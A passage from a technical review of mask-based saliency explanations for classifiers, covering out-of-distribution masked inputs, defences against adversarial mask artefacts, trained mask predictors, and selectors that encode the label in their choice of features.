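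The last result is surprising, because generated words should produce the most natural sentences. When Chang and colleagues ran a similar test on images, removing random pixels from 1,000 photographs, generative models did best. The results probably differ because neighbouring pixels reveal most of what a missing pixel looked like, while the rest of a sentence often doesn't reveal a missing word. A sentence with generated words can be natural but mean something else, and then the classifier *should* change its answer. So low accuracy doesn't always mean that the input was out-of-distribution.

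Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on masked inputs so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. Their *Counterfactual Training* adds a copy of every training example that keeps the label but has most of the words removed at random. This lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the replacements they retested, which did not include generated words.

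Explanations for the retrained models scored worse. On the SNLI dataset, Hase and colleagues tried random small sets of words to find ones that would preserve the prediction. With only the selected words, the ordinary models were on average 1.5 points more confident than with the full input, while the retrained models were 15.4 points less confident. On BoolQ, removing the words selected by a similar search lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 in retrained ones.

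They take this as evidence that masks score well on ordinary models partly because unfamiliar inputs make it easy to push confidence to 0 or 1. That is plausible, but retraining may also have taught the models to rely on more words, so that removing a few matters less. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

These searches didn't use gradients, so the problem isn't specific to gradient descent. With the same compute budget, random search found better word masks than a gradient-based search on all five datasets in the main comparison.

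Counterfactual Training makes sense for someone about to train a classifier. It doesn't help with a fixed classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different model, which may rely on different evidence. Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that it completely removes the influence of the random seed.

*Hard to Explain* (2024) leaves the classifier alone and restricts the inputs instead. In its formal definition, a masked input $\tilde{x}$ counts as changing the prediction only if

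$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(\tilde{x}) = 1$$

where $\pi$ is a function that returns 1 for inputs within the distribution. This would rule out the tabby-cat mask if $\pi$ recognised the altered photograph as unnatural. But $\pi$ usually has to be learned too, and a mask that exploits a quirk of $f$ might also exploit one of $\pi$.

### Restricting the mask

Smoothness penalties and coarse masks, the oldest defences, suppress all fine patterns, including detail that might be real. Chang and colleagues found that a total variation penalty reduced artefacts further, but too much of it erased parts of the explanation. They also found that the mask had to be coarser when masked regions were filled with a constant colour than when they were filled with generated content. Even with generated content, masks that were too fine produced small artefacts outside the objects, so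 they used a mask of 56 by 56 values.

Randomly shifting the photograph loses little detail, but it only stops patterns that rely on exact alignment with the pixels. A broad pattern, such as a large swirl, could survive the shifts.

Kolek and colleagues measured how much these constraints help. They counted the edges in the masked image that weren't in the original and divided by the number of edges in the original. Across 500 ImageNet photographs, this *hallucination score* was extremely high for masks without smoothness constraints and almost zero for smooth ones. A low score doesn't prove that a mask is good, because an adversarial pattern could also work without creating detectable edges.

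Fong and Vedaldi tested this more directly by taking masks learned with blur, smoothing them further and thresholding them to leave plain regions without fine pattern. They then replaced these regions in 5,000 photographs with a constant colour, noise or blur. The class probability fell quickly in all three cases, so the effect of the masks didn't depend on their fine structure or on any one replacement. A comparison with random regions of the same size would make this more convincing, since grey or noise can lower the probability almost anywhere.

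### Changing the replacement

An adversarial pattern depends on the contrast between the photograph and its replacement. If the replacement changes at every step, a pattern that works with one replacement may fail with the next. Dabkowski and Gal therefore use a random mixture of blur, colours and noise when training a mask predictor. SEAMS uses a randomly distorted copy of the photograph. However, each replacement still introduces evidence of its own. Dabkowski and Gal accept that artefacts may still occur, and they also add a smoothness penalty.

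Generated content is a more ambitious solution. Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, learns a probability of keeping each pixel:

1. Start with a probability of 0.5 for every pixel.
2. Use the probabilities to draw a batch of random masks whose values are almost exactly 0 or 1.
3. Fill in the removed pixels with a generative model that sees only the pixels that remain.
4. Run the classifier and use its gradients to update the probabilities.
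5. Repeat for 300 batches, which took about a minute per photograph.

Two features of FIDO therefore make such masks harder to produce. The generated content keeps the image closer to the training distribution, and the nearly binary masks can't darken thousands of pixels by 2%.

Chang and colleagues tested six replacements with a preservation objective on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, using two measures on which lower is better. The first, localisation error, is the share of photographs that fail the box test described earlier. The second is Dabkowski and Gal's *saliency metric*. To compute it, they cropped each photograph to the smallest rectangle containing the mask, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. Cropping prevents any pattern in the mask from reaching the classifier. The metric equals $\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$, where $a$ is the crop's share of the image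 and $p$ is the class probability on the crop.

| Replacement | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Constant mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

CA-GAN, the strongest generative model of the six, had by far the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues defend this result as Fong and Vedaldi did, by arguing that small regions don't match large labelled boxes. The saliency metric supports this argument, since the classifier could recognise the class from the smaller crops.

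On 1,000 of the validation photographs, FIDO with blur scored 0.763 on the saliency metric, compared with 1.097 for the ordinary mask with blur. Replacing blur with CA-GAN lowered FIDO's score to −0.092, so the generated content improved the score more than the nearly binary masks did.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested generated content in three explanation methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Generated content improved the deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.200 to 0.177 for a sliding patch, from 0.136 to 0.117 for LIME, and from 0.153 to 0.131 for a learned mask. The deletion test replaced pixels with grey, so it wasn't designed to favour generated content.

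However, the learned mask in this comparison came from a modified version of the 2017 algorithm. Adding the generative model to the original algorithm hadn't improved its heatmaps, so Agarwal and Nguyen dropped the penalties and the random shifts. Their version starts with nothing removed and adds two mask positions at a time until the class probability falls to chance. Most of the improvement in locating objects came from this change, which alone lowered the localisation error from 29.35% to 24.4%. Using generated content as well lowered it slightly further, to 24.03%.

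Agarwal and Nguyen also disagree with Chang and colleagues about the objective, and recommend deletion for generated content. The generative model they used had learned to fill a hole from its surroundings. A preservation mask requires the reverse, generating a whole background around one kept object, and the model put feathers and beaks into that background. Chang and colleagues' evidence for preservation was clearest with a weak replacement, so both groups may be right about the cases they examined. A better generative model might make preservation work too.

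Even a better generative model may restore the evidence that a mask removes, so Kolek and colleagues avoid generated content. If we remove a dog's ear and the model generates another, the classifier's score stays high and the ear looks unimportant. With a preservation objective, the mask can leave out the ear for the same reason. The explanation then depends on what the generative model can fill in as well as on what the classifier uses.

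*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) also argues that generated content constrains the masks too strongly. It keeps FIDO's random masks but fills the gaps with *knockoffs*, synthetic features that imitate the correlations among the real ones without carrying extra information about the label.

### Restricting the network's response

Another approach, from Wagner and colleagues, allows fine detail in the mask but filters the gradients during optimisation. According to *HyenaPixel* (2024), it discards gradients that would push an activation layer's output beyond an upper or lower bound. This makes it harder for the mask to develop patterns that work by driving hidden units to unusual values. Wagner and colleagues report that the defence needs no hand-tuned settings and preserves edges and colours. Unlike a smoothness penalty, it requires access to the network's internal layers.

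*HyenaPixel* applied it to newer networks and found smoother, denser explanations for transformer-based models than for classic convolutional ones. This could reflect a real difference in what the networks use, or the filter could work differently on the two types of network.

Elliott and colleagues penalise internal changes instead of blocking them. They don't learn a mask. They alter the photograph directly and use the size of the change at each pixel as the saliency map. The altered photograph $x'$ minimises

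$$(M(x') - T)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \lVert C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the original class's lead over its strongest rival, $T$ is a negative target, and $C^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$. The middle term makes it expensive to use changes that grow as they pass through the network.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, adding this term lowered the localisation error from 46% to 43% when each version used its best threshold. Grad-CAM had an error of 48% and extremal perturbations 52%. The improvement is modest and may be slightly overstated, because Elliott and colleagues used the first 1,000 of those photographs to choose which layers to penalise.

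### Do regularisers draw what people expect?

Smooth, compact regions look like objects, so a strongly smoothed mask can look sensible even when the classifier relies on scattered details. A smoothness penalty also can't distinguish a scattered adversarial pattern from a real texture that covers the whole image.

Some of the tests have the same bias. Chang and colleagues measured artefacts by the share of the map outside the labelled box, and generated content did best. But when the classifier uses the object's surroundings, this measure also counts correct explanations as artefacts. In one of their examples, FIDO highlighted parts of a net around a fish, and they think the classifier used the net. The chocolate-sauce spoon could be miscounted in the same way.

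Kolek and colleagues object that smooth masks can't separate a relevant pattern from an irrelevant one in the same place. Their alternative, ShearletX, applies the mask to *shearlet coefficients*, which describe an image as a sum of small elongated patterns at different positions, sizes and angles. Two penalties limit how many coefficients the mask keeps and how much of the image remains visible. The mask can then keep the strings of a harp and remove a child behind them.

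ShearletX also has some protection against invented edges. A sharp edge requires coefficients that stay fairly large at very fine scales. Multiplying coefficients by mask values between 0 and 1 can't make them larger, so it can't create a new edge in an idealised continuous image. Real images have finite resolution, though, and ShearletX's average hallucination score was moderately higher than that of smooth masks, but far below the worst scores of unconstrained masks. ShearletX also retained more class probability for the amount of image information it kept. It took about five times as long to run as a smooth mask.

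The objection therefore seems right that smooth masks don't give complete explanations. If a smooth mask highlights a dog's face and the result holds with a different replacement for the masked pixels, the face probably matters, but a texture elsewhere may matter too. Removing the smoothness constraint doesn't solve this, because scattered points could be evidence or an adversarial pattern. A reasonable check is to shift the photograph under a fine mask and try replacements that the optimisation never used. If the prediction still changes in the same way, the mask is more likely to mark real evidence.

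### Using masks to detect adversarial images

Fong and Vedaldi also used learned masks to detect *adversarial images*, which someone has altered almost invisibly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They created these images with one standard attack, and the resulting masks looked abnormal compared with those for clean photographs. A second classifier, trained on 4,000 masks, distinguished clean from adversarial images with 93.6% accuracy on another 1,000.

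Applying a mask to its adversarial image often reversed the attack too. The classifier's original prediction returned to first place for 40.64% of 5,000 images and was always in the top five. These 2017 results show that masks can respond to an adversarial pattern already in the input, but the results cover only one attack, which wasn't designed to evade mask-based detection. Elliott and colleagues note that attackers can often circumvent defences against adversarial images, so the 93.6% may not hold against an attacker who knows about the detector.

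## Training a network to predict masks

Most of the image masks described so far were optimised separately for each photograph. A *mask predictor* is a network that learns from many photographs to output a mask directly. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and each new mask then takes a single forward pass. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023), a survey of faster explanation methods, calls this approach *amortised* and notes that balancing speed against explanation quality is difficult.

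Predicting a mask is much faster than optimising one for each photograph. Dabkowski and Gal's 2017 predictor could process more than 100 photographs per second on a standard graphics card, whereas optimisation normally takes more than 100 steps per photograph. Some newer methods still optimise each mask separately. Trędowicz and colleagues, for example, run a new SEAMS optimisation for each image and target class.

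A predictor also overfits differently from ordinary mask learning, which fits one mask to one photograph. Training fits the predictor's millions of parameters to a dataset, and people then use its masks to explain predictions on new photographs.

### The objective and the network

Dabkowski and Gal train their predictor to minimise

$$L(m) = \lambda_1 TV(m) + \lambda_2 A(m) - \log f_c(\tilde{x}_m) + \lambda_3 f_c(\tilde{x}_{1-m})^{\lambda_4}$$

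Here $TV$ is the smoothness penalty and $A(m)$ is the average mask value. The image $\tilde{x}_m$ keeps only the region the mask selects, and $\tilde{x}_{1-m}$ has that region removed. The logarithm is therefore a preservation objective and the last term is a deletion objective.

Each term in the loss prevents a different failure. The smoothness penalty discourages adversarial masks. The area penalty discourages masks that keep the entire photograph, which would do very well on all the other terms.

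With preservation alone, the mask can leave out most of the evidence. In a photograph of several seals, the smallest sufficient region contained little more than part of one seal's face, yet the classifier was over 90% confident in "seal". The mask can also mark too little to recognise if only deletion is used, as with the points on the tiger beetle's legs. When both are used, the mask covers all the seals and the region it keeps is still recognisable as a seal.

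The exponent $\lambda_4$, set to 0.3, keeps the penalty large enough to encourage further deletion when the probability is already low. With $\lambda_3 = 5$, a remaining probability of 0.01 adds 1.26 to the loss, but would add only 0.05 without the exponent.

The printed penalty weights, $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, don't fit the paper's definitions. The area term is defined as the average mask value, which is at most 1, so keeping the whole photograph would add only 0.001 to the loss and the penalty would barely push the network towards smaller masks. The area term was probably computed as a sum over pixels, so reusing these weights requires checking the scale of each term.

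The predictor is a *U-Net*, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges the grid in steps, adding back finer features at each step. It can therefore locate an object on the coarse grid and still draw a fairly sharp outline. A ResNet50 already trained to classify ImageNet images does the shrinking, and its parameters stay fixed. The final mask has a quarter of the photograph's resolution in each direction, which also limits fine adversarial patterns.

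### Fake labels and random replacements

The predictor received each of 250,000 ImageNet training photographs along with the name of a class. When the class was always the correct label, the predictor learned to ignore the class name and mask the dominant object. The dominant object usually matches the label, so the class name added little information.

Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by supplying a fake class 30% of the time and applying only the area penalty in those cases. The best mask for a fake class is then empty, so the predictor has to use the class name. After training, it returned no mask when they asked about an Irish setter in a photograph that didn't contain one.

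However, fake labels may cause a problem when the classifier is wrong. Suppose it classifies a photograph of a wolf as "husky", and a user requests the mask for "husky". The classifier based this prediction on something in the image, but the predictor was trained to return an empty mask for any class that the dataset's labels mark as absent. The predictor may therefore fail on the classifier's mistakes, which are often the predictions people most want explained.

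Choosing the replacement at random, as described earlier, keeps the predictor from adapting to any single one. The replacement is a strongly blurred copy of the photograph half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. Dabkowski and Gal say this greatly improved the masks but don't report a measurement.

They trained separate predictors for three classifiers and tested them with the box test described earlier. The localisation error was 39.8% for AlexNet, 36.9% for GoogLeNet and 36.7% for ResNet50. On GoogLeNet, the masks that Fong and Vedaldi optimised separately for each image had an error of 43.1%, and a centred box covering half the image had an error of 46.3%.

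### Does a shared network prevent overfitting?

Dabkowski and Gal argue that a mask optimised for one image will "greatly overfit to the image" and so needs a strong smoothness penalty, which makes the mask blurry. They expect a shared network to act as a regulariser, because it has to produce masks for many images with the same parameters. They think this makes it harder to produce an adversarial pattern tailored to one image, though they accept that it is still possible in theory.

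The improvement from 43.1% to 36.9% is weak evidence for this because the two methods differ in other ways. The predictor has a preservation term, random replacements and a finer mask, and its encoder had already learned to recognise ImageNet objects. A fair test would optimise individual masks with the same objective and resolution, but the paper doesn't report one.

They also trained another predictor from random initial parameters on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and its masks looked sensible. This suggests that a pre-trained encoder isn't essential. But they judged these masks only by eye and didn't compare them with individually optimised ones.

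A result in Żołna, Geras and Cho's *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (2018) is evidence against the argument. As a baseline for their own method, they trained a predictor on ImageNet against one fixed ResNet50. The predictor produced adversarial masks even though it was shared across the whole dataset. Its localisation error was 53.5%, worse than that of the centred box.

They support the adversarial interpretation with a second test. They removed the regions the predictor selected and gave the images to 37 other classifiers, most of which failed to recognise them. When they filled the holes using nearby pixels, accuracy rose dramatically, so the surrounding pixels still held enough evidence to reconstruct much of what was missing. Scattered holes would have the same effect even without an adversarial pattern. Either way, the mask hadn't removed the evidence cleanly.

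This baseline had no smoothness penalty, preservation term or random replacements. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, added a smoothness penalty and tuned the settings. Their predictors for a fixed classifier had errors of 39.7% to 41.2% with a single objective, and 35.7% with both preservation and deletion. They used a different set of photographs, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the gap from the baseline is too large for the change of photographs to be the main reason.

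A shared network therefore doesn't by itself prevent adversarial masks. It can work well with a suitable objective and penalties, but these experiments didn't measure how much of the benefit came from sharing.

### Unusual inputs

Sharing a network also creates a new risk. The predictor learns what usually matters in its training data, so it may highlight the same thing in a photograph where the classifier relied on something else.

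Suppose that a classifier recognises dogs by their faces in 99% of the training photographs and by a watermark in the other 1%, and that highlighting the face in a watermarked photograph adds 3 to the loss. Always highlighting the face then adds only 0.03 to the predictor's average loss per photograph, so training does little to teach it the exception. When a mask is optimised for a single watermarked photograph, the full 3 counts towards the loss. If the watermark never appears in the training data, the training loss doesn't penalise the predictor for missing it.

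It can be hard to tell whether a pattern in a predicted mask comes from the classifier or from the predictor. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor that outputs a mask for every class in one pass. On photographs of animals, it often highlighted the heads. They suggest this is because most training photographs of animals show the head unobstructed. But the classifier and the predictor were trained on the same photographs, so either could have learned to focus on heads.

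Comparisons with other methods can help show whether an association comes from the classifier or the predictor. In a photograph of a train, the predictor highlighted the tracks, and so did Grad-CAM, RISE, extremal perturbations and iGOS++. None of these other methods uses a trained predictor, so the classifier probably did rely on the tracks. In a photograph of a horse, the predictor's mask spread to some bars below the animal, while the other four methods put most of the importance on the horse. The predictor, rather than the classifier, may have learned to associate horses with bars. Covering the bars and running the classifier again would be a more direct test.

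A predictor can also learn to find objects in general instead of the evidence for a particular class. Stalder and colleagues masked photographs of dogs and recorded the probability that VGG16 assigned to "dog". It was 58.0% on the original photographs, 57.6% with their predictor's dog mask and 5.9% with its cat mask, so their masks were specific to the class. When they trained the same network with Dabkowski and Gal's objective, the cat mask still kept most of the evidence for the dog, with a probability of 57.6% compared with 61.2% for the dog mask.

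The experiment by Stalder and colleagues shows that a mask predictor can preserve the classifier's score without distinguishing between classes. They used a different architecture and changed some of the settings, so it isn't a test of the original predictor.

In their own training, they also used the dataset's labels instead of the classifier's predictions. They say this helps explain objects that the classifier missed, but assumes that the classifier performs very well on the training set. When the classifier is often wrong, such a predictor may show where the labelled object is rather than what led to the mistake.

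### Evidence about shifted data

Few studies directly test mask predictors on data from a new source. A brief literature search found no such tests from 2025 or 2026, and none from those years on classes missing from the predictor's training data. The closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of learned explainers.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of recurring patterns. On GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, both became less faithful when the text differed from their training text. Faithfulness fell less for text from a different period than for text from a different domain or text written to mislead the model.

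It was also larger when the average products of pairs of activation values had changed more. The paper uses these averages to derive a bound on the loss that doesn't depend on the type of explainer. Mask predictors could plausibly have a similar problem, but they do a different job and the bound doesn't cover them.

A network trained to predict explanations can produce worse ones than the method it learned from, even without a shift in the data. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of signals such as heartbeats by dividing each prediction among parts of the signal. The full method takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat, and a network trained to predict its results is about a thousand times faster. Faithfulness was 0.872 for the full method and 0.556 for the network, measured as the rank correlation between the importance assigned to a part and the change in the classifier's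 output when generated signal replaced that part.

Menadjiev and colleagues say that the network "tracks" the full method on real data, which seems generous. Their main comparison gives a slightly lower value of 0.828 for the full method, but the gap is still large. Part of the gap may exist because the network was trained with a different removal operator, so the result doesn't isolate how much is lost by predicting an explanation instead of computing it.

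### Detecting poor predictions

Users could keep most of the speed of predicted explanations if they knew which ones to distrust. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) introduces two ways to estimate which explanations are unreliable when a network predicts Shapley values. In its example, a language model classified a restaurant review as negative. The predicted explanation missed the phrase "not amazing" and wrongly marked "Better than" as evidence for the negative label.

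One estimate, *deep uncertainty*, comes from training several predictors with different random seeds. If predictor $j$ gives feature $i$ the value $a_i^{(j)}$, the uncertainty for an input with $d$ features is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \operatorname{Var}_j\big(a_i^{(j)}\big)$$

It is zero when all the predictors agree, and grows as they disagree. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 20 predictors.

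The other estimate, *learned uncertainty*, uses an additional network to predict how far the explanation is from one computed by sampling. It requires only one explanation network, but the additional network must be trained on sampled explanations.

They tested both estimates on two text datasets and two tabular ones, with 4,000 examples from each. Keeping only the half of the explanations that seemed most reliable lowered the average squared error in every case:

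| Dataset | All predicted explanations | Most reliable half |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News (article sharing) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

On the two text datasets, learned uncertainty was almost as good at choosing explanations as sorting them by their true errors.

For the less reliable explanations, the method computes a new explanation by sampling and takes a weighted average of it and the predicted one. The weights depend on how uncertain the prediction is and are chosen on separate data. On two of the datasets, the sampled explanations were less accurate than the predicted ones, so replacing the predicted ones made the results worse. Averaging the two still reduced the error, because each contained some information that the other lacked.

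These results don't show that either estimate would catch the failure on unusual inputs. Twenty predictors trained on the same data could all learn that dogs' faces matter and produce similar wrong masks for a photograph where the watermark matters. The network that estimates learned uncertainty has a similar weakness, since it learns about errors from the same data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test shifted data in their main experiments, and they didn't test images or masks.

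Users can also check a predicted mask, like any other learned mask, against its own objective by running the classifier on the selected region and on the rest of the photograph. The check takes two forward passes and doesn't rely on the predictor's training data, but a mask that is adversarial or much larger than necessary can still satisfy the objective.

Another option is to improve each predicted mask with a short optimisation. In *Learning to Explain*, Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023) first train a predictor on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one for each class, and then adjust its parameters for up to 25 steps on each new photograph. For vision transformers, the predictor outputs only 196 values, one per patch, which leaves little room for fine adversarial patterns even though it has many parameters.

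This adjustment should help when the original prediction is wrong, but it makes overfitting to one image possible again. For each image, the method keeps the version that scores best on a chosen metric, or the original prediction if the adjustment doesn't help. Barkan and colleagues chose versions using two of the four metrics in their evaluation, so scores on those two partly measure how well this selection worked.

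### Two classifiers that use different evidence

A network that predicts masks perfectly for one classifier can predict the wrong masks for another. Żołna and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset in which every image consists of two identical copies of a smaller image, side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another uses only the right. They make the same predictions, but a correct mask covers the left half for the first classifier and the right half for the second.

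Żołna and colleagues wanted masks that show all the evidence any good classifier could use, so they look for a predictor $m$ that works across classifiers:

$$m = \underset{m'}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[S(m', f)\big]$$

The score $S$ is high when removing the selected pixels leaves the classifier $f$ uncertain and the selected region is small. The average gives more weight to classifiers that perform well, including on images with the selected pixels removed. In the example, both classifiers get equal weight, so the mask has to cover both copies.

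Nobody can average over every possible classifier, so they approximate it by training the classifier and the predictor together:

1. Start with an ImageNet classifier and an untrained mask predictor.
2. Train the classifier for one step, on both the original images and images with the selected pixels removed.
3. Add the updated classifier to a pool.
4. Choose the newest classifier half the time and a random older one otherwise.
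5. Train the predictor for one step to make the chosen classifier uncertain when the selected pixels are missing.
6. Discard some of the older classifiers and return to step 2.

Suppose the initial classifier uses the left of the two copies. The predictor learns to remove that copy. The classifier then trains on images where only the right copy remains and learns to use it, so the predictor has to remove the right copy too. This training also makes an adversarial pattern less useful, because the classifier learns to recognise images that contain it.

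Step 5 uses entropy to measure uncertainty. Entropy is highest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, so the predictor can't succeed by making one breed of dog look like another. It could if it only had to lower the probability of the correct class.

The approach lowered localisation error to 36.1%, compared with 53.5% for a fixed classifier. Ten training runs gave errors between 36.0% and 36.3%, so random variation between runs can't explain the improvement. However, the comparison overstates the improvement, because a fixed classifier can do much better with a smoothness penalty and both objectives.

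Most of the improvement came from continuing to train the classifier rather than from keeping a varied pool. Using only the newest classifier gave an error of 36.5%, close to that of the full method. Sharing image-processing layers between the predictor and the classifier was also important. With separate layers, the error was 46.8%, or 55.5% if the classifier was also fixed.

### Classes missing from training

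Żołna and colleagues also tested their method on classes that neither the predictor nor the classifier had trained on. They could do this because the predictor receives only the image, not a class name. They divided ImageNet's classes into six groups and left progressively more groups out of training. The table shows the localisation error for 50 classes included only in the full training set and for 200 classes included in every training set.

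| Share of classes in training | 50 held-out classes | 200 classes always in training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (nothing held out) | 35.6% | 36.7% |
| 95% | 36.7% | 37.0% |
| 90% | 38.2% | 37.8% |
| 80% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 38.7% |
| 20% | 46.5% | 41.3% |

The two groups may not be equally difficult, so it is better to compare each column with its own first row. When half of the classes were missing from training, the error rose by 3.9 percentage points for the held-out classes and by 2.0 for the others. So about half of the rise for the held-out classes came from having less training data overall, and the additional error from a class being unseen was small. When the network was trained on only 20% of the classes, its error on the held-out ones was about the same as that of the centred box.

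This is good evidence that the predictor can find unfamiliar objects, but it also shows that the predictor can do so when the classifier wasn't trained to recognize them. A classifier that wasn't trained on the class "zebra" has no evidence for "zebra" to highlight, so a mask around a zebra mostly means that the predictor has learned to find prominent objects. The photographs also came from ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't test the predictor on data from a different source.

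### Why the mask no longer explains one model

In the two-copies example, the new mask covers both halves of the image, and both contain evidence. But if a hospital uses the classifier that looks only at the left copy, half of the highlighted pixels have no effect on its predictions.

The classifiers in the pool also differ from the original classifier, because they kept training on images with regions removed. Like the retrained models that Hase and colleagues studied, they may have learned to rely on evidence that the original ignored. Phang and colleagues agree that such masks may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier.

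Żołna and colleagues cite medical imaging as a case where finding everything relevant to a diagnosis matters more than explaining one model. That goal is reasonable, but their pool covers only a small part of the space of possible classifiers. All its members are versions of one ResNet50 from a single training run on one dataset, so they could share blind spots and artefacts. A later section covers the artefacts.

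### Which components matter

Mask predictors had become complicated by 2020, and Phang and colleagues tested which components were worth keeping. Their predictor is a convolutional network with only two layers. It takes the internal activations of a ResNet50 classifier as input and isn't given a class name. They changed one component at a time and chose the version with the lowest localisation error on 50,000 photographs held out from ImageNet's training set.

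| Version | Fixed classifier | Changing pool |
|---|---|---|
| One objective (preservation or deletion) | 39.7% to 41.2% | 34.0% to 40.3% |
| Both, with entropy for deletion | 35.7% | 33.4% |
| Both, reading only the last two groups of layers | 36.1% | 33.2% |
| Both, reading only the first group of layers | 48.2% | 71.9% |
| Last two groups, removed pixels blurred | 36.2% | 34.2% |
| Last two groups, removed pixels filled in by CA-GAN | 39.4% | 33.6% |
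| Last two groups, removed pixels filled in by DFNet | 39.6% | 38.7% |

They concluded that three choices mattered: using both objectives, reading the classifier's later layers, and continuing to train the classifier. Filling in the removed pixels with a generative model (CA-GAN or DFNet) didn't improve localisation, and neither did forcing the masks to be nearly binary. The changing pool of classifiers may reduce the need for realistic replacements, because the classifiers learn to handle images with missing regions.

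These components are necessary for locating objects, which isn't the same as explaining a classifier. The saliency metric runs the classifier on a crop around the mask, and lower scores are better. The version with both objectives scored 0.07 for a fixed classifier and 0.13 for the changing pool. So the changing pool helped to find the object but did worse on a metric that involves the classifier's own output. DFNet also improved the saliency metric, although it made localisation worse. The simpler recipe, with the classifier kept fixed, is probably better for explaining a particular model.

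Phang and colleagues also found that a predictor needs surprisingly little data. A predictor trained with the changing pool on 10 photographs from each of the 1,000 classes had a localisation error of 38.5% on ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 35.8% for the fully trained version. They emphasise a smaller increase of 0.7 points, which is relative to a predictor trained on all the photographs, but for the same limited number of steps.

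The variety of classes mattered more than the number of photographs. Training on 10 photographs from each of 1,000 classes worked better than training on 125 from each of 100 classes, although the second set is larger. The later layers of a classifier already contain a lot of information about where objects are, and a small network can apparently learn to extract it from 10,000 examples. However, 10 photographs per class will include very few of the unusual cases in which the classifier relies on something other than the object.

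## Selectors that encode the answer in the mask

Most of the mask predictors in the previous section were trained using a fixed classifier. L2X and INVASE, two methods from 2018, don't use one. They train a mask predictor, called a *selector*, together with a *label model*, a second network that predicts the label from the kept features alone.

These methods select features that are enough for a good prediction, in the hope that these are the ones that matter. But because the selector and predictor are trained together, the selector can learn to encode the label in its choice of features. The predictor can then infer the label from which features were selected, and hardly use their values.

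### The joint objective

Write $S$ for the selector and $g$ for the label model. The usual objective is

$$\min_{S,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim S(x)}\Big[L\big(g(x\odot m),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_i m_i\Big]$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping one feature. The selector outputs a probability for each feature, and the computer draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities. INVASE uses a size penalty like this one, while L2X keeps a number of features that the user sets in advance. The random draw blocks ordinary gradients, so L2X replaces it with a smooth approximation and INVASE uses reinforcement learning.

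Unlike a fixed classifier, $g$ changes during training and adapts to whatever masks $S$ produces.

The label $y$ can come from the dataset or from another classifier that is being explained. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, treat these as two versions of the same problem. The mask can come to encode the label in both, so keeping the explained classifier fixed doesn't prevent encoding if a newly trained network receives the masked inputs.

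### A code for ten digits

MNIST consists of images of handwritten digits, each with 28 by 28 pixels. Suppose we choose ten pixel positions near the edge, where the images are almost always black, and number them from 0 to 9. The two networks can then classify the images like this:

1. The selector processes the whole image and recognises a 7.
2. It keeps pixel number 7 and removes the other 783.
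3. The label model detects which position still has a pixel and outputs "7".

The selector does all the recognition, and the label model only looks up which label goes with the kept position. Training can develop such a code from a small chance correlation. If the selector happens to keep one position slightly more often for 7s, the label model can lower its loss by associating that position with 7, and the selector can then lower the loss further by keeping that position more consistently for 7s.

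The code works only if the label model can distinguish a kept pixel from a removed one. If both had the value 0, every masked image would look the same. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, mark removed features with a special symbol, which makes the mask fully recoverable. For continuous features, even a constant such as 0 reveals the mask, because real values almost never equal it exactly.

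Jethani and colleagues (2021) proved that, under the joint objective, one feature per input can be enough to predict the label if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. The proof assigns a different feature to each class. The selector determines the class from the whole input and keeps only that class's feature, so the label model can recover the class from the feature's position. The prediction loss is then zero and the size penalty is $\lambda$. A selector that keeps more than one feature on average has a larger penalty and can't achieve a lower prediction loss, so it can't be optimal.

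The lemma assumes that both networks are flexible enough to implement the code, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find that code. A similar code works when the input leaves some doubt about the label. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a selector keeps a patient's height when the full record makes pneumonia likely and their hair colour when the record makes a cold likely. The label model can then be as accurate as a model with the full record, although neither value on its own helps predict pneumonia.

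### Testing for a code

Jethani and colleagues also introduced a test called EVAL-X. It trains a separate network to predict the label from inputs with randomly chosen features removed, then runs the network on the selector's masked inputs. The random masks contain no information about the label, so the network has to learn from the values of the kept features.

On MNIST, L2X's own label model reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The independent evaluator scored 11.4% on the same selections, about what it would score by always predicting "1", the most common digit in the standard test set.

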